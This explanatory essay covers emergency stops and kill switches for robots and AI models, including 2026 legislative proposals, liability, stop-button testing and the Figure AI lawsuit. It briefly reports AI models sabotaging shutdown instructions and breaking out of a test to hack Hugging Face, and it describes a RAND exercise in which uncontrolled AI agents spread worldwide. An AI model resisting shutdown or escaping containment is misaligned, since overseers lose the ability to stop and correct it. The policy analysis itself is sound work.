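The idea of a general legal duty for robots predates all of these texts. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, with a model licence for designers in its annex. Under the licence, designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives. Parliament only asked the European Commission to propose legislation, and the Commission never turned the licence into law. The closest later provision is the stop procedure in Article 14.

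### What the 2026 proposals would switch off

On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. According to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), the one-touch control would turn off a robot's emotional mode, though headlines mentioned an off switch. The ministry worries that users become emotionally dependent on these machines. With its emotional mode off, a robot could still move and walk into someone.

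Rules on motion are more likely to come from other standards in the same package. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists nine planned standards, including electrical and mechanical safety, data recording and electromagnetic compatibility. The electromagnetic compatibility standard could also make humanoids harder to disable with a pulse.

According to N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026), the ministry was asking the public whether to start drafting the package. Each draft has an 18-month deadline, which puts the finished drafts in about mid-2028. The humanoid makers UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot are among the main drafters.

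In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act concerns large AI models. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to refuse new requests, block users, cut a model's computing power, disable single functions or shut the model down. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps in proportion to the danger. The developer would carry out the order, since the bill gives officials no means to do so themselves. Incidents that could trigger an order include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

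The bill would cover few robot makers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies only if the computing power used to train the system cost over $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A shutdown order could still affect robots that rely on a hosted model, though not those that run their model on board. If the hosted model stops responding while a robot is carrying a pan of boiling water, what the robot does next depends on the fallback its maker has built in. Developers might also have to switch dependent services to an earlier version of the model, which could change how a robot behaves in the middle of a task.

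US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It is doubtful whether the bill would have covered that incident, because it excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders. By late November it was still in committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended in January.

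Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026) that companies would treat a legal minimum as a target and stop competing on safety. He also thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a power quickly enough to end an intrusion. The second objection is stronger, because officials would have to learn of the incident, consult other departments and issue an order before the developer acted, and the bill allows 15 days for the initial report.

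California has gone less far. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch for advanced AI systems (The Indian Express, 2026). About two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required such switches. The newspaper also reports practical objections: AI systems run in many data centres with backup equipment, a hacker could take over the switch, and there is no agreement on who should control it.

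| Proposal | What it would switch off | Who would act | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's ethics standard | A humanoid's emotional mode | The user | Consultation on starting a draft |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | A large AI model, or some of its functions | The developer, on a government order | House committee |
| California's order | Advanced AI systems, by a method yet to be chosen | Undecided | Expert panel |

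None of the three would give someone beside a dangerous robot a new way to stop it moving.

### A delivery robot in a public street

Suppose a six-wheeled delivery robot is driving along a pavement when a woman falls in front of it. Its software takes her leg for a kerb. The robot pushes against her, backs off and tries again. Four parties might have the power to stop it:

| Who | What they can know | How soon they can act | How they could abuse the power |
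|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | That a person is under the wheels | About 5 seconds, with an obvious button | Pranks, theft of the cargo |
| Remote operator | Camera view, speed and route, but perhaps not the space under the robot | 5 to 10 seconds after an alarm, up to a minute without one | Keeping the robot moving to meet a delivery target |
| Maker | Whether other robots have the same fault | Hours or days | Disabling robots over unpaid fees or outside repairs |
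| Police | What else is happening in the street | Perhaps 10 minutes | Stopping robots that record police conduct |

The bystander can best see that the robot is trying to climb a leg, and can act first. An operator who checks 20 robots in turn, for three seconds each, would take 27 seconds on average to look at this one, unless it raised an alarm. It might not raise one, because its software has classified the leg as a kerb and the repeated attempts as ordinary climbing.

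Public stop buttons could pay for themselves even if some people press them for fun, which is the usual objection to them. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots, each of which passes 2,000 people a day, and one person in 100,000 presses the button without reason. That makes 20 needless stops a day, or 7,300 a year. If each stop costs £5 in delay, the total is £36,500 a year. The buttons would cover that cost if they prevented one £100,000 injury every two and a half years. The stop also need not unlock the lid, so a thief would gain little by pressing the button.

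Some laws give bystanders much less. Virginia's 2017 law, the first American state law on pavement delivery robots, required brakes and a plate with the owner's contact details and a unique number. The plate helps people find out who is responsible after an accident, but a bystander during the accident would have to read the number, call and wait for someone to answer.

The remote operator should decide when the robot may move again, after someone has looked underneath it. The bystander can't judge whether the robot is fit to drive, and the robot would just try to climb again. In the Cruise accident, the dragging began because the car moved off before anyone knew where the pedestrian was.

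Only the maker can tell whether a software update has given every robot of that model the same fault. If it has, stopping one robot is not enough, but halting the whole fleet at once also creates hazards. If 2 per cent of a fleet of 1,000 robots are crossing a road when the command arrives, 20 of them stop in front of traffic. Each robot should therefore have a few seconds to clear the road before separate hardware stops it. The delay must be short because a robot that is wrong about its position may move into danger during those seconds.

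Police can close the street, free the woman and keep people away. They rarely know how the robot works, but they don't need a password to press a button on its body. For a stop at a distance, it is safest for them to instruct the operator, who can check that the order is genuine, question it if it seems improper, and record it. The few seconds' delay matters less because police can still use the button.

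Regulators act later still and depend heavily on what the company tells them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the accident, and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Such a suspension can prevent a fleet's next accident but cannot stop one already in progress.

### Remote disabling by makers and states

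Makers and dealers can already disable some machines remotely. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had stolen almost $5 million of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. The thieves moved the machines to Chechnya, then found that someone had locked the equipment remotely.

A company that can stop a robot remotely can also use that power against its own customers. In 2023 the Polish security research group Dragon Sector reported finding code in Newag trains that kept them from starting after they had been in a rival firm's workshop. Newag denied installing any such code. The dispute shows why a buyer might distrust a remote stop even if it is never used, since the owner can't easily tell a safety lock from a commercial one. A maker could reduce this distrust by publishing the conditions for a remote stop and giving the owner a signed record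 of each stop.

Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* applies the idea to weapons. The essay appeared after the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, along with American-supplied tanks, helicopters and other equipment for about three army divisions. ISIS then used some of this equipment to seize the Mosul Dam. A kill switch could have disabled the captured weapons without air strikes.

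Its proposed mechanism is an expiry date. The weapon works after that date only if it receives a coded renewal by satellite, which the supplier sends routinely unless someone has stolen the weapon. A captured tank therefore needs no command to stop, so its captors gain nothing by shielding its antenna. With renewals every 30 days, a captured tank stays usable for 15 days on average. Daily renewals cut this to half a day, but then a satellite failure lasting more than a day would disarm the army that owns the tanks.

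Three parties could hold the switch. The simplest choice is the army that receives the weapons, but this arrangement fails if that army's government collapses. If the supplying country held the switch, many buyers would choose another supplier. If the United Nations Security Council held it, any permanent member could veto its use.

The essay also sets out the risks. A switch may fail when the owner needs it, or an enemy may hack it and use it in battle. Tanks start without a key so that a crew under fire can't be stranded by losing one. Exporters who trusted the switch might sell more weapons, and if buyers then learned to bypass it, the world would be worse off.

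The risk of hacking seems enough for an army to reject the switch unless each weapon has its own key. If one key worked on every tank, an enemy who stole it could disarm them all at once, which is worse than the loss the switch was meant to prevent. An expiry date is easier to justify for an armed robot than for a crewed tank, because the robot has no crew to protect.

States can also limit who gets robots by requiring export licences, though a licence has no effect on a robot that has already left the country. From 29 December 2026, exporters in China will need licences for certain legged robots, joints and software because of possible military uses, according to Global Times.

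### Why a private pulse device is usually illegal

Pulse devices and jammers, which drown out radio signals, transmit energy on frequencies that other people have a right to use. The US Communications Act bans wilful interference with licensed radio communications and restricts the sale and use of jammers, with an exception for the federal government. Local police forces are not exempt, nor are shopkeepers on their own premises. In Britain, the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes it an offence to use equipment for deliberate interference.

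In 2012, a man in New Jersey kept a satellite-navigation jammer in his company pickup truck so that his employer couldn't track him. When he drove near Newark airport, the jammer interfered with a navigation system for landing aircraft. He wasn't targeting the airport and probably didn't know that his device could affect it. The Federal Communications Commission proposed a fine of $31,875.

A person who fires an electromagnetic pulse at a robot has even less control over what the pulse reaches. Owners may destroy their own robots, but they have no right to transmit a pulse that also reaches their neighbours' phones and medical equipment. If the robot belongs to someone else, the person who fires the pulse may also have to answer for the damage to it.

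Few people can therefore lawfully use an electromagnetic-pulse device on a robot. A laboratory can do so inside a shielded chamber, and armed forces can do so on a test range after coordinating their frequencies. A government agency can use one elsewhere if a law authorises it, as American law does for certain agencies facing threatening drones. Those powers concern aircraft, so they would not obviously cover a delivery robot on a pavement. A court might excuse someone who used an illegal device to save a life, but the possibility of being excused afterwards is not a reason to carry one. Pressing the stop button, lifting the robot's wheels off the ground or pulling out its battery is faster and does not involve radio law.

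### Who pays when a stop fails or fires wrongly

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court may order the maker to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if the maker refuses or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction.

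An emergency stop that fails when pressed is an obvious malfunction. Cases are harder when the stop works but someone is hurt. For example, a humanoid may halt on command and then fall onto the person who pressed the button. Its maker would argue that the stop worked, and the injured person would argue that a safely designed robot would have sat down first. The EU requirement that a stop create no further risks supports the injured person.

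False trips usually cause financial loss rather than injury. If a monitor stops a warehouse robot 40 times a year for no reason, the owner loses working time. The directive doesn't compensate businesses for that, so the owner has to rely on the sales contract. If a false trip brings a drone down on a pedestrian, the injury counts in the same way as one from a failed stop.

This division affects how people set the sensitivity of a monitor. The owner loses money to false trips every week, while a missed danger harms a stranger, perhaps once in ten years. An owner who considers only the weekly losses will turn the sensitivity down or bypass the sensor. Liability corrects this by making the people who chose the setting compensate the stranger, but only if someone can prove what the setting was. The maker should therefore store records of every stop, reset and change of setting where neither a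 crash nor a power cut can erase them.

Several people may share the blame. A maker can be liable for contacts that welded together, and an owner for leaving the button untested for five months. Remote staff who saw a person under the robot and let it move may also have been careless. A bystander who pressed a public button in good faith would probably not be liable in most places. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by stating this outright, so that fear of having to pay doesn't make people hesitate.

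### How much testing is enough

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a rule for deciding whether someone was careless. A precaution is due if its cost B is less than the probability P of the accident multiplied by the loss L:

B < PL

The rule applies well to the daily button test. In the earlier example of 10,000 robots with 40 failed stops a year, yearly testing left about two people a year pressing a button that didn't work, so P is 0.0002 for each robot. If such a press leads to £1 million of harm, PL is £200 a year. A one-minute test on each of 250 working days costs about £83 at £20 an hour, so an owner who skips it is careless by this rule. If the harm is only £100,000, PL falls to £20, which justifies a weekly test at £17 a year but not a daily one.

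A button test checks only the hardware, while a drill also checks whether anyone notices the danger, knows that they may act and can find the control. For the street robot, the operating company could lay a padded dummy in its path on a closed road, without warning the remote staff, and time how long the robot takes to stop. It could then ask someone who has never seen the robot to stop it, to learn whether a stranger can find the button, which a failure rate would not show.

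Drills should include a false alarm and a restart. Staff who have only practised pressing the stop button may not know how to decide whether a robot is fit to move again.

### Commercial pressure and the Figure AI lawsuit

A maker decides how good a stop to build long before any court considers it, often while trying to impress investors. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid maker Figure AI, alleges in a lawsuit against the company that pressure to impress investors weakened its safety work. He filed the complaint in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

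Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (2025), a blog account of the complaint, lists its main allegations. In impact tests, the Figure 02 robot produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold and high enough to fracture a skull. A malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee when it punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about six millimetres deep. Staff worked close to the robots without the required barriers or reliable emergency stops. The company allegedly dropped a certification for the emergency stop and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance.

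Gruendel also claims that executives presented a detailed safety plan to investors and cut it back after the funding round closed. Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, five weeks after a favourable review, citing a change in business direction.

According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, the company says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court. When these accounts appeared in late 2025, the company had not yet filed its response and no court had ruled, so they show only what each side claims.

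The allegation concerns only certification. A robot without a certified emergency stop can still have a button that works, but there is no independent evidence of how often the button fails, and people standing next to the robot can't tell by looking.

DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes two Californian statutes that protect employees who raise concerns. One covers employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. The other presumes retaliation if an employee is dismissed within 90 days of complaining about working conditions, though the employer can rebut this. The first is easier to use when a law plainly requires the missing feature. A clear duty to fit a tested emergency stop would therefore help an engineer who argues for one inside the company, as well as the person who later needs it. The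 duty would also partly answer Thierer's fear of a false baseline, because a company under pressure to ship may do less than the minimum if the minimum is optional.

### Deciding without knowing the cause

A person who sees one robot hurting someone can stop it first and find out why afterwards, but governments facing thousands of dangerous machines may not be able to do the same. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency". A total of 50 people, including current and former senior officials, played the US president's top security advisers.

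In the first half of each two-hour session, a cyberattack had taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it, and the responses the players favoured for each possible attacker were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had acted on its own, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

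Players looked for steps that made sense whatever the cause, including a plan for neutralising dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. In every run they doubted that the government could carry out a mass shutdown, and they wanted to know whether it could stop only the riskiest machines. To do that, it would need to know which machines were in use and where, and it would need working contacts at the companies that ran them, as well as reliable built-in shutdown switches and manual backups. The players thought the country lacked both the plan and the means.

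The exercise is weak evidence of how a real attack would go, because RAND wrote the scenario and the players only discussed it. It is more convincing evidence of what experienced officials would lack during one, because the same gap appeared with four different groups.

A rough calculation shows why they wanted to be selective. Suppose a share s of the robots of one type is under hostile control, each of those does harm H if it keeps running, and stopping a healthy robot does harm C. Stopping every robot of that type is better when

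sH > (1 − s)C, or s > C/(C + H)

If a hijacked delivery robot does £10,000 of harm and stopping a healthy one does £50, a blanket stop is right once one robot in 200 is under hostile control. For a hospital robot whose absence does £5,000 of harm, the threshold is one in three. These thresholds don't depend on the cause of the attack, so officials could set them in advance and act before they knew who was responsible. They would still need an estimate of s for each type of robot, and a register showing where to send the order. The register could be based on the tamper-proof identifier in China's proposal, which its drafters intend for tracing responsibility after an incident.
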